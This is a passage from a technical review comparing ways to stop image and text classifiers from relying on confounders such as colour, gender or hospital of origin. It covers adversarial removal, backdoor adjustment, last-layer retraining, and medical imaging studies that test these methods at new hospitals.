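The skew reduced accuracy. A network trained only on greyscale pictures scored 93.0% on colour test pictures, while one trained in the ordinary way on the skewed data scored 89.0%, even though that data included colour pictures. The table gives average accuracy over the colour and greyscale tests.

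| Treatment | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 88.5 |
| Oversampling the rare combinations | 89.1 |
| Adversary with confusion loss | 83.8 |
| Adversary with gradient reversal | 84.1 |
| Joint prediction of object and colour, corrected for the skew | 90.3 |
| Separate classifiers, using the one that matches the picture | 88.9 |
| Separate classifiers, scores summed | 92.0 |

Both adversaries did worse than no treatment. Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundant encoding, where features that are useful for the task also reveal the confounder. In their illustration, a bank wants to assess loans without regard to gender but needs to know each applicant's job, and a job as a nurse suggests that the applicant is a woman. An adversary that penalises traces of colour may likewise penalise features that distinguish the objects. In their plots of the learned features, adversarial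 training mixed colour with greyscale, as intended, but it also mixed the classes.

The previous section suggests a more specific cause, which is that these adversaries tried to hide colour across all ten kinds of object at once. Because the label causes the picture here, R should instead be independent of colour among pictures of the same kind of object. A network whose predictions were fully independent of colour could reach at most 55% accuracy on the skewed data, by the same argument as Zhao and Gordon's bound. These networks evidently stopped well short of independence, but the penalty still pushed them towards a bad solution.

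The predictions also became more dependent on colour with the adversaries. For each class, the measure takes the test pictures assigned to it and gives the share in the more common version, colour or greyscale. The average share was 57.4% with ordinary training, about 60% with the adversaries and 50.4% with summed scores. The measure doesn't show which version was more common, so the adversarial networks may have learned to predict the opposite of the training link, as the best marginally independent rule does in the running example.

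The joint method predicts a probability for each of the 20 combinations of object and colour, divides it by the combination's frequency in training, and sums over colour. Without the division, accuracy was 87.3%. Landeiro and Culotta's joint classifier, the worst of their methods, did not include this division. In the running example, dividing P(y,z|x) by P(y,z) gives a quantity proportional to P(a|y)P(b|z), and summing over z leaves only the evidence from A.

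An ensemble of five ordinary networks scored 90.0%, so gains of a point or two aren't strong evidence that a method handles the confounder better. But the summed scores, which used only one network, did beat the ensemble.

The ranking of the other methods depended on the data. When Wang and colleagues replaced the greyscale pictures with pictures of similar objects from another collection, ImageNet, oversampling was 78.6% accurate, below ordinary training at 79.4%, because the network memorised the few pictures it saw repeatedly. The adversaries were 74.1% and 73.1% accurate, and the method that summed scores was 83.5% accurate.

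They also trained networks to recognise attributes such as smiling in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with gender as the confounder. Oversampling did best, with a mean average precision of 77.6% (weighted so that men and women counted equally), against 76.3% for summed scores, 74.7% for ordinary training and 71.9% for the adversary. The average attribute was less skewed than the objects (80% of its examples came from one gender), and the dataset was large, so repeating rare examples did less harm.

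### How summing scores relates to backdoor adjustment

The best method on the skewed pictures has one encoder and two classifiers, one for colour and one for greyscale. Each training picture updates the encoder and only the classifier that matches it. For a new picture, both classifiers give every class a score, s(y,z,x), and the prediction is the class with the highest sum:

ŷ = argmax_y Σ_z s(y,z,x)

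Like the backdoor formula, Wang and colleagues' method makes a prediction for each value of Z and combines the predictions with weights that don't depend on the input. Weighting the classifiers by P(z|x) instead would bring back the link between object and colour. But the backdoor formula averages probabilities, while their method adds scores, which are log probabilities up to a constant, so it multiplies the probabilities.

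This difference matters in the running example. When A is 1, the two classifiers give odds of 36 to 1 and 4 to 9 in favour of Y = 1, and the backdoor sum gives a probability of 0.64. Averaging the scores instead takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80, the same as reweighting gives. The training link's effects on the two groups cancel when one averages logarithms but not when one averages probabilities. (Summing without dividing by two gives odds of 16 to 1. The decision is the same, but the probability is too confident.)

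The cancellation is exact only because the link is symmetrical. Otherwise, one would first have to correct each classifier for how common each label was in its group. Wang and colleagues make this correction, although it cancels out of the sum on their skewed images.

Separate classifiers are also more flexible than Landeiro and Culotta's logistic regression, in which Z can only raise or lower the score by a fixed amount. But each classifier is trained on few examples of some classes, here 250 pictures of each rare combination. This probably explains why the matching classifier alone scored 88.9%.

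### Clinical notes from two institutions

In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tested Landeiro and Culotta's method on 4,405 patient histories. The task was to detect drug abuse, and the confounder was where each history came from. About 41% of the notes from the University of Washington recorded drug abuse, compared with 20% of those from MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records. Ding and colleagues think the difference reflects how each site selected its notes more than how common drug abuse was.

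They measured the link by a ratio, α, which is the share of positive notes from MIMIC divided by the share from Washington. α was 0.4 in training, and they varied it from 0 to 10 in testing while holding the overall shares of positive notes and of each source fixed. Combining these values with different mixtures of the two sources gave 1,287 settings, each repeated five times. They compared logistic regression with and without backdoor adjustment, using v = 10. They scored each model by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a model that ranks every positive note above every negative one.

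With word features, AUPRC ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 without adjustment and from 0.90 to 0.94 with it. When positive notes became more common at MIMIC, adjustment raised AUPRC by up to 0.04. With embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a text into a vector, the gain was up to 0.06. When the shift was in the opposite direction, adjustment lowered AUPRC by 0.01 to 0.02.

That asymmetry is to be expected, although Ding and colleagues think it raises questions about where the method applies. Lowering α below 0.4 makes Washington's style a better sign of drug abuse than in training, so a model that relies on that style does better. In the running example, the accuracy of a classifier that follows B would likewise rise from 86% to 95% if Y always equaled Z.

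In a second paper, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) summarised each model by the slope of a line relating AUPRC to log α. A slope of zero means performance doesn't depend on the shift. They added embeddings from Llama 2, a large language model, and a second task, detecting hate speech in posts from two sources. In training, α was 0.33. The table gives slopes for notes with 48% positive examples and posts with 44%.

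| Features | Notes, unadjusted | Notes, adjusted | Posts, unadjusted | Posts, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | −0.024 | −0.001 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | −0.024 | 0.001 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | −0.027 | −0.003 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

The larger Llama model was no more robust than the smaller one. On the posts, adjustment removed nearly all of the slope for word features but only about half of it for Llama. Ding and colleagues kept v at 10 throughout and note that the best value may depend on the number of features. Llama embeddings have thousands of features, so they might need a larger v.

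A model can have a flat slope and still perform poorly, as one that guesses at random would. The adjusted word model had some of the flattest slopes but usually a lower AUPRC than the models with embeddings, especially on hate speech. Neither paper tested an adversary.

### Subtracting the confounder's effect from each feature

Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, proposes a method between adjustment and removal. It edits a finished representation, as LEACE does, but it uses the label to decide what to subtract:

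1. Train a network as usual, and take the features from the last layer before the output.
2. On the training data, fit a linear regression of each feature on both Y and Z: X_j = μ_j + β_jY + γ_jZ + W_j, where W_j is the residual.
3. Subtract γ_jZ from each feature, and fit a new logistic regression to predict Y from the results.
4. For a new case, subtract γ_jZ using that case's own Z and the value of γ_j from training, then apply the new classifier.

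The last step doesn't need the new case's label, but it does need its Z.

In the running example, the regression coefficient on Z is 0 for A and 0.9 for B, so A is unchanged and B becomes B − 0.9Z, which has the same average for either value of Z whatever the label. A logistic regression then gives B − 0.9Z no weight and relies on A. But B − 0.9Z takes a different value for each combination of B and Z, so a nonlinear classifier could recover Z from it perfectly. In this example, such a classifier would have more information about Z after the edit than before.

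Neto tested the method on coloured handwritten digits. Colour matched the label in 98% of the training images, and in 98%, 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the images in six test sets. Neto compared the method with no treatment and with a form of balancing that discarded common combinations and added 24 rotated copies of each rare image. Across 100 repetitions, accuracy without treatment fell steadily as the match between colour and label weakened. Balancing reduced the fall. Neto's method stayed accurate on all six test sets, though it did worse than no treatment on the one with the same 98% match as the training images.

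Neto explains that balancing cleans only the training data, so the features of the test images still vary with colour. This can't be the whole reason, because the colour of the test images would not matter if balancing had trained the network to give colour no weight, as in the running example. The network probably still used colour somewhat, since each rare combination had only 600 original images. The comparison is also uneven, because Neto's method was given the colour of every test image and the balanced network was not.

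A common older method, linear residualisation, regresses each feature on Z alone and keeps the residuals. Neto (2020) compares the two in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*. For standardised variables and one confounder, a feature's covariance with the label is β after Neto's adjustment and

β(1 − ρ²)

after residualisation, where ρ is the correlation between Y and Z. In the running example, ρ is 0.8, so residualisation leaves A with only 36% of its covariance with the label. It subtracts 0.48Z from A, although Z has no effect on A, because A and Z are both related to Y. This is the linear version of the mistake a marginal adversary makes.

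In simulations, the error of the residualised models varied widely across nine test sets that differed in the link between Y and Z, while the error of Neto's models was fairly stable. Both methods assume a linear relationship. When the relationship was not linear, predictions from Neto's method still depended on the confounder among cases with the same outcome. Replacing the linear regressions with more flexible curves removed this dependence.

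### Newer benchmarks

*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) compared an adversary with several other treatments on six datasets, training on confounded data and testing on data without the confounding. Its own method penalises dependence between the prediction and Z among examples with similar labels, based on whether pairs of examples that differ more in their predictions also differ more in Z. This also works for continuous variables, such as the direction of the light in a photograph.

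The table gives results for four of the datasets. The reweighting method is Group DRO, which minimises the error in the worst-performing group. The figures are worst-group accuracy for MNLI (the sentence pairs with negation words) and accuracy averaged over classes for the other three.

| Task and confounder | Ordinary training | Adversary | Group DRO | DISCO | Trained without the link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
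| Sex from faces, skin tone | 74.4 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| Type of bird, background | 73.0 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| Direction of face, lighting | 60.7 | 69.2 | – | 80.4 | 97.6 |
| MNLI, negation words | 61.6 | 35.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | – |

The adversary did much better here than in Wang and colleagues' tests. It beat ordinary training on every dataset except MNLI, where it greatly hurt performance, and was close to group DRO on the first two tasks. It also improved results on two regression tasks with synthetic images. But on the five image datasets, it recovered only 15% to 65% of the performance lost to the confounder. DISCO also tries to make predictions independent of Z, so its better results are evidence against this form of adversary more than against removal in general.

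In a further test with two confounders, Kavak and colleagues penalised only one, and the predictions became less sensitive to both. So removing a recorded confounder doesn't always increase reliance on an unrecorded one, although it does in the extended running example.

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) investigates what happens when a developer corrects for the wrong variable. It cites a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex didn't help, because the model relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women.

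They recreated this problem in four datasets. In their X-ray version, a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images for one sex and 80% for the other. With ordinary training, models scored 89.8% on data with these links and 65.9% on data without them. They trained 306 models across the four datasets, using group DRO, resampling, separate classifiers like Wang and colleagues', and CFair, which aligns the representations of different groups among examples with the same label.

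The choice of groups mattered more than the choice between group DRO and resampling. Ordinary training gave 70.5% accuracy for the worse-off group on the second attribute (sex, in the X-rays). Averaged over the two methods, this accuracy fell slightly to 69.4% with balancing on that attribute, but rose to 77.9% with balancing on the combinations of label and true confounder, and to 79.2% with balancing on all three variables. With the wrong groups, CFair lowered the AUC by as much as 0.14. A visible gap between men and women is therefore not enough reason to treat sex as the confounder.

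Group DRO and resampling also tolerated errors in the recorded confounder. Their results began to worsen when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but they still beat ordinary training. Separate classifiers and CFair were less reliable under such errors and often did worse than ordinary training.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining leaves the confounder in the representation and changes only how the final classifier uses it. The developer trains a network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on held-out data. When each combination of Y and Z is equally common in the held-out data, the method is called deep feature reweighting.

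In the running example, the representation would still contain A and B, so a probe could still recover Z, but the refitted classifier would rely on A. The method depends on the network having learned A. Ordinary training favors learning it because adding A to B lowers the label loss from 0.584 to 0.445 bits, even though it changes no decisions. *BiasFlow* (2026) makes the related point that high worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network has become invariant to the confounder.

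In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1 in each stage, keeping the amount of data fixed. Last-layer retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Earlier researchers had found puzzling gains even when the two were equally unbalanced. The worst-group accuracy after retraining was close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio. On these benchmarks, retraining the last layer on balanced data achieves much of what training the whole network on balanced data does, with far less computation.

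The next table gives worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks. The figures for ordinary training and automatic feature reweighting come from *Let Samples Speak* (2025), and the others from *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), so small differences may reflect different set-ups. Automatic feature reweighting is a form of last-layer retraining that needs no group labels to fit the layer. It gives more weight to examples the original network did badly on, and Hill and colleagues argue that it works because those examples come mostly from rare groups.

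| Treatment | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
| Reweighting by group | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |

Waterbirds is the task with birds and backgrounds. In CelebA, the label is blond hair and the confounder is gender. In CivilComments, the label is whether an online comment is toxic and the confounder is whether it mentions a demographic group. All three treatments beat ordinary training on every dataset, but none was best on all four. These comparisons don't include an adversary, and Kavak and colleagues' comparison doesn't include last-layer retraining, so the evidence on how adversarial removal compares with last-layer retraining is indirect.

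*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) criticizes deep feature reweighting because it needs group labels and because the rare groups are too small to represent their populations well. The paper adds that the problem gets worse with several confounders. For example, a binary label and three binary confounders give 16 groups to balance.

### How the studies chose their settings

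A comparison can favour a method if the researchers tune it using data that a developer would not have. But if Z is recorded, a developer can estimate performance without the link by weighting each group equally in held-out training data. In the running example, A scores higher on this estimate, although B has higher ordinary held-out accuracy. The rare groups again make the estimate imprecise. With 1,000 held-out examples, each rare group would have about 50, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of nearly 6 points.

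| Study | Confounder | Link in training and test | Treatments | Result | Z labels used for tuning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, objects | Colour | 95% skew, then none | Ordinary; oversampling; adversary; summed scores | Accuracy 88.5; 89.1; 83.8–84.1; 92.0 | Not stated |
| Wang and colleagues, faces | Gender | 80% average skew, then none | Ordinary; oversampling; adversary; summed scores | Average precision 74.7; 77.6; 71.9; 76.3 | Yes |
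| Ding and colleagues, notes | Source | α = 0.4, then 0 to 10 | Ordinary; backdoor adjustment | AUPRC 0.87–0.95; 0.90–0.94 (word features) | No, v = 10 in the main tests |
| Ding and colleagues, posts | Source | α = 0.33, then varied | Ordinary; backdoor adjustment | Slope −0.041; −0.002 (word features) | No, v = 10 |
| Neto, digits | Colour | 98% match, then 98% to 10% | Ordinary; balancing; subtracting Z's effect | Subtraction most stable (accuracy shown only in plots) | None reported, but Z needed for each test case |
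| Kavak and colleagues, faces | Skin tone | Linked, then none | Ordinary; adversary; group DRO; DISCO | Accuracy 74.4; 84.6; 84.0; 86.0 | Yes, validation data without the link |
| Alloula and colleagues, four datasets | Pacemaker, gender and others | 87.5% match, then none | Ordinary; group DRO and resampling with the right groups | Worse-off group 70.5; 77.9 | Same settings for all methods |
| Hill and colleagues, four datasets | Background, gender and others | Rare-to-common ratio 0.05 to 1 | Ordinary; last-layer retraining | Gains only with better-balanced held-out data | Z used to set the balance |

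## Whether removal helps at new hospitals

The controlled experiments left out much of what changes at a new hospital, including the scanners, the laboratories, and the patients' ages and illnesses. When the confounder Z is the hospital itself, a new hospital is also a value of Z that was not in the training data. Even if the training hospitals can't be identified from a representation, the new hospital could still be. Medicine has the most tests of such changes because researchers can train a model on one hospital's public images and test it on another's.

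### Chest X-rays from five other collections

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Each network was trained to predict one of four labels: fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or no abnormality. The confounder was the patient's age, sex or race, or sex and race combined. For each of the 16 pairs of label and confounder, they trained networks using six methods, with 12 settings per method and three random starts per setting.

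Two of the methods used an adversary to try to remove information about the confounder from the representation. Ganin and colleagues' method did this across all patients together, and the other did it among patients with the same diagnosis. The remaining methods were ordinary training, resampling, group DRO and a general technique that averages a network's weights during training.

Yang and colleagues mainly measured the gap in error rates between groups, not accuracy. For the three diseases, they compared how often the network missed the disease in each group, and for the fourth task, how often it classified a sick patient as healthy. A network that misses 10% of cases in one group and 15% in the other has a gap of 5 points, while one that misses 30% in both has no gap, even though it misses more cases in each group.

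They chose the models using only the Boston data. They first discarded any model whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. For each method, they then took the remaining model with the smallest gap in Boston, measured its gap on the external data, and subtracted the smallest gap that any model achieved there. This excess, averaged over 42 combinations of dataset, task and confounder, was lowest for the adversary that hid the confounder among all patients.

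This is good evidence that removal can narrow gaps at hospitals not used in training, but the reported p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ makes it look stronger than it is. A rank test on two sets of 42 results could not give a p-value below 10⁻²⁵. Yang and colleagues resampled the settings 1,000 times, and their test apparently compares the resamples, which gives any stable difference a tiny p-value. The 42 settings also overlap heavily. Judging by the tasks and attributes each collection records, 16 of them come from the Californian data, including all eight that involve race.

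In every setting, models with a higher AUC in Boston tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, and the models that passed the screening still had satisfactory AUCs on the external data. In Boston, adversarial removal and group DRO could close a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults in the rate of missed enlarged hearts, while keeping AUC similar to that of ordinary training. But for the "no abnormality" task, models with smaller gaps had lower average precision and F1 scores, and the reliability of their probabilities differed more between groups. Removal therefore made errors more equal with little loss of AUC, but Yang and colleagues do not claim that it made the models more accurate at new hospitals.

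The adversary that ignored the diagnosis did best, which is a little surprising because disease causes the image and conditional independence would produce equal miss rates. The conditional adversary may have been harder to train, as Makar and colleagues suspected of their conditional penalty.

In this study, a small gap in Boston was a poor guide to the gap elsewhere. The two were negatively correlated in five of the 16 combinations of task and confounder, and only weakly positively correlated in three more. Choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the confounder gave smaller external gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Probe accuracy can therefore help rank models, even though it can't prove that removal has worked.

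### Pathology models that recognise the hospital

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from thin slices of stained tissue, which laboratories now scan at high magnification. Laboratories differ in how they cut and stain the tissue and in which scanner they use, so each leaves a signature in its images. Even foundation models trained on slides from many hospitals pick up these signatures.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small patches of tissue from five types of cancer and five medical centres. Using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, logistic regression identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. They also took each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in the feature space and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same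 centre. This ratio, which they call the robustness index, was above 1 for only one of the ten models.

The signatures also caused errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 got a patch's cancer type wrong, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the patch, compared with 20% expected by chance.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether ComBat, a standard statistical correction developed for gene-expression data, helps. ComBat estimates how each centre shifts and stretches each feature, then undoes this. They used four collections of slides, each with two diagnoses and two centres, and built training sets of a fixed size with increasingly strong links between diagnosis and centre. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each diagnosis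 comes from only one centre. In the running example's training data, V is 0.8.

They trained classifiers at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and tested them all on slides with no link. Their score, AUCC, is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V, so it reflects both accuracy and stability. In the running example, ordinary training would produce classifiers that follow A at the three weakest links, with 80% accuracy on unlinked data, and B at the two strongest, with 50% accuracy. This gives an AUCC of about 69. A classifier that always followed A would score 80.

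With six foundation models, two ways of combining a slide's patches into one prediction and four collections, there were 48 configurations. ComBat lowered the AUCC in 34 of them and raised it in 14, for an average change of −0.63 points. The effect depended on the collection:

| Task | Configurations with a lower AUCC | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skin tumours, benign or malignant | 10 of 12 | −0.9 |
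| Lymph nodes, with or without cancer | 3 of 12 | +1.6 |
| Breast cancer, two types | 11 of 12 | −2.3 |
| Lung cancer, two types | 10 of 12 | −0.9 |

The choice of foundation model mattered far more than the correction. Without ComBat, the average AUCC ranged from about 65 to 85.

This experiment tests confounding shift, not performance at new hospitals, because the test slides came from the same two centres as the training slides. It also makes the link between centre and diagnosis artificially tight, with no overlap at V = 1. Since AUCC combines all five levels of V, the score doesn't show whether ComBat hurt performance at realistic levels or only at extreme ones.

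### Studies that report gains

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, reached a more favourable conclusion about such corrections. Their benchmark, PathoROB, has 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, and all 20 foundation models they tested were affected to some degree by which centre an image came from. Normalising the stain colours or correcting the features for batch effects, without retraining the model, reduced the risk of serious diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it. Part of their evidence comes from classifiers trained on data in which hospital and diagnosis were linked, so it too concerns confounding shift more than unseen hospitals.

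Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, tested models on hospitals that supplied no training labels. They fine-tuned two foundation models, UNI and CONCH-v1.5, with an MMD penalty on the differences between hospitals among patches with the same diagnosis. The tasks were distinguishing two types of lung cancer, using patches from six hospitals, and two types of kidney cancer, using patches from three. In one version, they trained on labelled patches from one hospital and unlabelled patches from the target hospital, and the penalty used the classifier's predictions in place of the missing labels. In the other, they trained on labelled patches from four hospitals and tested on the other two.

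| Task and data | Model | Balanced accuracy without the penalty (%) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung, unlabelled target patches | UNI | 78.8 | +6.0 |
| Lung, unlabelled target patches | CONCH-v1.5 | 76.2 | +8.1 |
| Kidney, unlabelled target patches | UNI | 93.3 | +3.2 |
| Kidney, unlabelled target patches | CONCH-v1.5 | 86.0 | +10.8 |
| Lung, unseen hospitals | UNI | 81.6 | +2.2 |
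| Lung, unseen hospitals | CONCH-v1.5 | 80.5 | +2.0 |

Only the last two rows measure accuracy at hospitals that contributed no data to training. In the other rows, the model was tested on the unlabelled patches it had adapted to, although most of the gain remained on new patches from the target hospital.

In this table, going from one labelled hospital to four without the penalty raised lung accuracy by 2.8 points for UNI and 4.3 for CONCH-v1.5. Labelled data from three more hospitals seems to have helped at least as much as the penalty did, though the comparison is rough because the one-hospital and four-hospital results average over different combinations of hospitals.

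Vardi and colleagues measured the remaining hospital information separately. For lung cancer with UNI, they compared how tightly patches clustered by diagnosis and by hospital, using a ratio that is lower when clustering by diagnosis is stronger, and it fell from 1.00 to 0.46. When they used the adapted models to classify whole slides, accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +12.0 points, but each hospital had only 12 to 43 slides.

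Adversarial training can also remove much of the hospital information with almost no change in diagnostic accuracy. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, added a small trainable network to each of 11 frozen encoders and trained it against an adversary that predicted the hospital. The data were 4,029 breast cancer patches from four hospitals. With one encoder, UNI2-H, the AUC for predicting the hospital fell from 0.96 to 0.51, while accuracy at distinguishing two types of breast cancer stayed at 92%. Across all 11 encoders, diagnostic accuracy rose by an average of 0.4 points and diagnostic AUC fell by an average of 0.009.

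All four hospitals contributed training slides, so this experiment did not test performance at a new hospital. Zhang also kept only patches that another model had already classified correctly and with high confidence, so the signs of disease in them were probably strong enough to survive considerable interference. A later paper, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026), reports that a similar adversary maintained or improved diagnostic performance, particularly outside the training domain.

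Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned the encoders of ten foundation models to make them less sensitive to stains and scanners. The average robustness index on PathoROB, which uses a different scale from the original ratio, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. On 63 whole-slide tasks, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten models improved. On a separate set of tasks with small patches, the average accuracy of a linear classifier rose only from 83.2% to 83.3%.

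These performance benchmarks use their standard data splits, which don't systematically put some hospitals in training and others in testing. The results are evidence that the fine-tuning did not damage the features, but they don't measure how much accuracy would improve at a new hospital.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distillation to Customise Debiased, Disease-Specific Pathology Foundation Models*, came closer to isolating how much an adversary helps on outside data. They trained small networks to imitate three large foundation models on 1,133 breast cancer slides from 40 sites, with and without an adversarial penalty on features that identify the site. On three outside collections, the penalty raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 points on average across eight small networks and never lowered it. But they trained a new slide classifier on each outside collection,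 so the classifier had labelled examples from the same source as its test slides. One of the test sets had only about 26 slides. They also don't report how much site information the penalty removed.

### Scanning the same tissue twice

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, used a stronger design than any of these, but without an adversary. They scanned the same slides on several scanners and trained classifiers with two extra penalties, one for differences between scanners in the features of the same tissue and one for differences in the final predictions.

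The main task was to predict survival in colorectal cancer. The models were trained on 2,250 patients and tested on 2,875 from a separate clinical trial. A laboratory in the UK and another in Norway each stained a slice of every test patient's tumour, and the Norwegian laboratory scanned its slice on five machines. With ordinary training, two versions of the same patient's tissue received the same classification 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the foundation model. The penalties raised agreement above 93% for six of the eight models.

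Accuracy also improved. The c-index, which measures how often a model correctly ranks patients by survival, rose significantly for seven of the eight. In a second task, predicting whether an early colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, AUC rose for all eight, with the largest gain from 0.63 to 0.73.

The paired scans are probably why this worked so well. Scanning one slide on two machines comes close to observing the counterfactuals in Veitch and colleagues' definition of invariance. Because the disease is the same in both scans, the penalties don't push the model to discard a real difference between a hospital with many severe cases and one with few. However, a model that gave every patient the same score would fully satisfy the second penalty. Henriksen and colleagues also found that weighting the penalties too heavily lowered accuracy. The best weight varied from 7.5 to 150 between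 models and tasks, so a developer would need separate data to choose it.

### A brain-imaging test over time and across hospitals

A brain imaging study gives reason to be cautious about such gains. In *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, Leming, Das and Im (2023) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease using 17,076 scans that Massachusetts General Hospital collected before 2019. Their adversarial method, MUCRAN, handled 11 confounders at once, including age, sex and several scanner settings, whereas CF-Net handled one at a time. After training, MUCRAN's predictions of all 11 were close to chance.

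They tested it on later scans from the same hospital, scans from Brigham and Women's Hospital, and scans from other hospitals. They matched patients and controls by age, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The abstract reports 84.6% accuracy on the later scans, compared with 72.5% without removal. It also reports 90.3% accuracy on the scans from Brigham and Women's.

Those figures cover only scans on which an ensemble of ten networks strongly agreed, and the 90.3% is for just 31 scans. The next table pools all the age-matched test data.

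| Scans included | Ordinary training | With removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those with strong agreement | 68.4% of 1,238 scans | 79.2% of 706 scans |
| All | 57.9% of 3,948 scans | 57.9% of 3,948 scans |

Removal made no difference across all the scans combined. It gained 5 points on older scans from other hospitals and lost 0.5 to 1.2 points on the other three groups of outside scans.

The comparison in the first row is uneven because each method was scored only on the scans it selected, and the method with removal selected far fewer. A network with ordinary training might also do better if it were scored only on its 706 most confident cases. Removal may make a network's confidence more trustworthy, which would be valuable in a clinic, but testing that requires comparing the two methods when both make predictions for the same share of scans.

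### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because the amount of lost accuracy they could recover varied. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* compared ten foundation models on two tasks. At new centres and on new scanners, performance stayed high for deciding whether a slide contained a tumour but clearly fell for sorting patches into several tissue types. This fall did not show up in cross-validation that mixed the sources, so a study that splits its data by slide, as Zhang's did, could miss both the problem and any benefit from fixing it.

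The strength of the link between hospital and diagnosis also matters. Vardi and colleagues used equal numbers of each diagnosis at every hospital, so their penalty could make the hospitals look alike without removing information about the disease. When they tried a target hospital with diagnoses split 70 to 30, the gains shrank by 40% to 72%, even though Cramér's V between hospital and diagnosis was only about 0.2, assuming the training hospital stayed evenly split. But link strength can't explain why ComBat helped on lymph nodes and hurt on breast cancer, since Carretero and colleagues tested both at the same five levels of link strength.

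Access to data from the target hospital is another candidate. It seems to help, since Vardi and colleagues' gains were larger with unlabelled target patches than without them. ComBat also needs slides from a centre before it can estimate that centre's effect. But access is evidently not enough, because the correction lowered the score in most configurations of Carretero and colleagues' experiment, even though the training data included both diagnoses from both centres at every level of V below 1.

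A third possibility is that ComBat is too simple, because it shifts and stretches each feature separately. In a related result, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* that a linear correction can leave bias if it assumes a confounder has the same effect at every site when the effect actually varies. Suppose a feature falls by 2 units per decade of age at one site and by 1 at another, and a pooled correction assumes 1.5. If patients are ten years older than controls at both sites, the correction leaves a false difference of half a unit between the groups, with patients lower at the first site and higher at the second.

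The evidence on this explanation is mixed. Henriksen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on one set of patients, and it identified the scanner for another set with at least 98.6% accuracy, so much of the signature is linear and consistent. When Vardi and colleagues froze UNI and trained only a small network on top of it, they kept 5.1 of the 6.1 points gained with target patches, but only 0.9 of the 2.2 gained at unseen hospitals. None of these studies compares a linear and a nonlinear correction while holding everything else constant.

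Loss of disease signal fits the ComBat results best. If one hospital has more cancer, a correction that ignores the diagnosis removes signs of disease along with the hospital's signature. Linear residualisation does the same. Under Neto's formula for linear residualisation, a feature that reflects only the disease would keep 94% of its covariance with the label at V = 0.25, 44% at V = 0.75 and none at V = 1. Carretero and colleagues describe ComBat as preserving biological variation but do not say whether they gave it the diagnoses. Including them would reduce the problem when hospital and diagnosis are less strongly linked, but could not solve it at V = 1.

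In the breast cancer results, CONCH and KEEP, two foundation models that learned from text as well as images, had the features least organised by centre before correction. Their four configurations started with AUCCs above 85 and lost 5.3 points on average, while the other eight started below 70 and lost 0.8. This is the expected pattern, since the CONCH and KEEP features had a lot of disease information to lose and not much hospital signature to remove. However, classifiers that are already close to guessing also can't lose as much.

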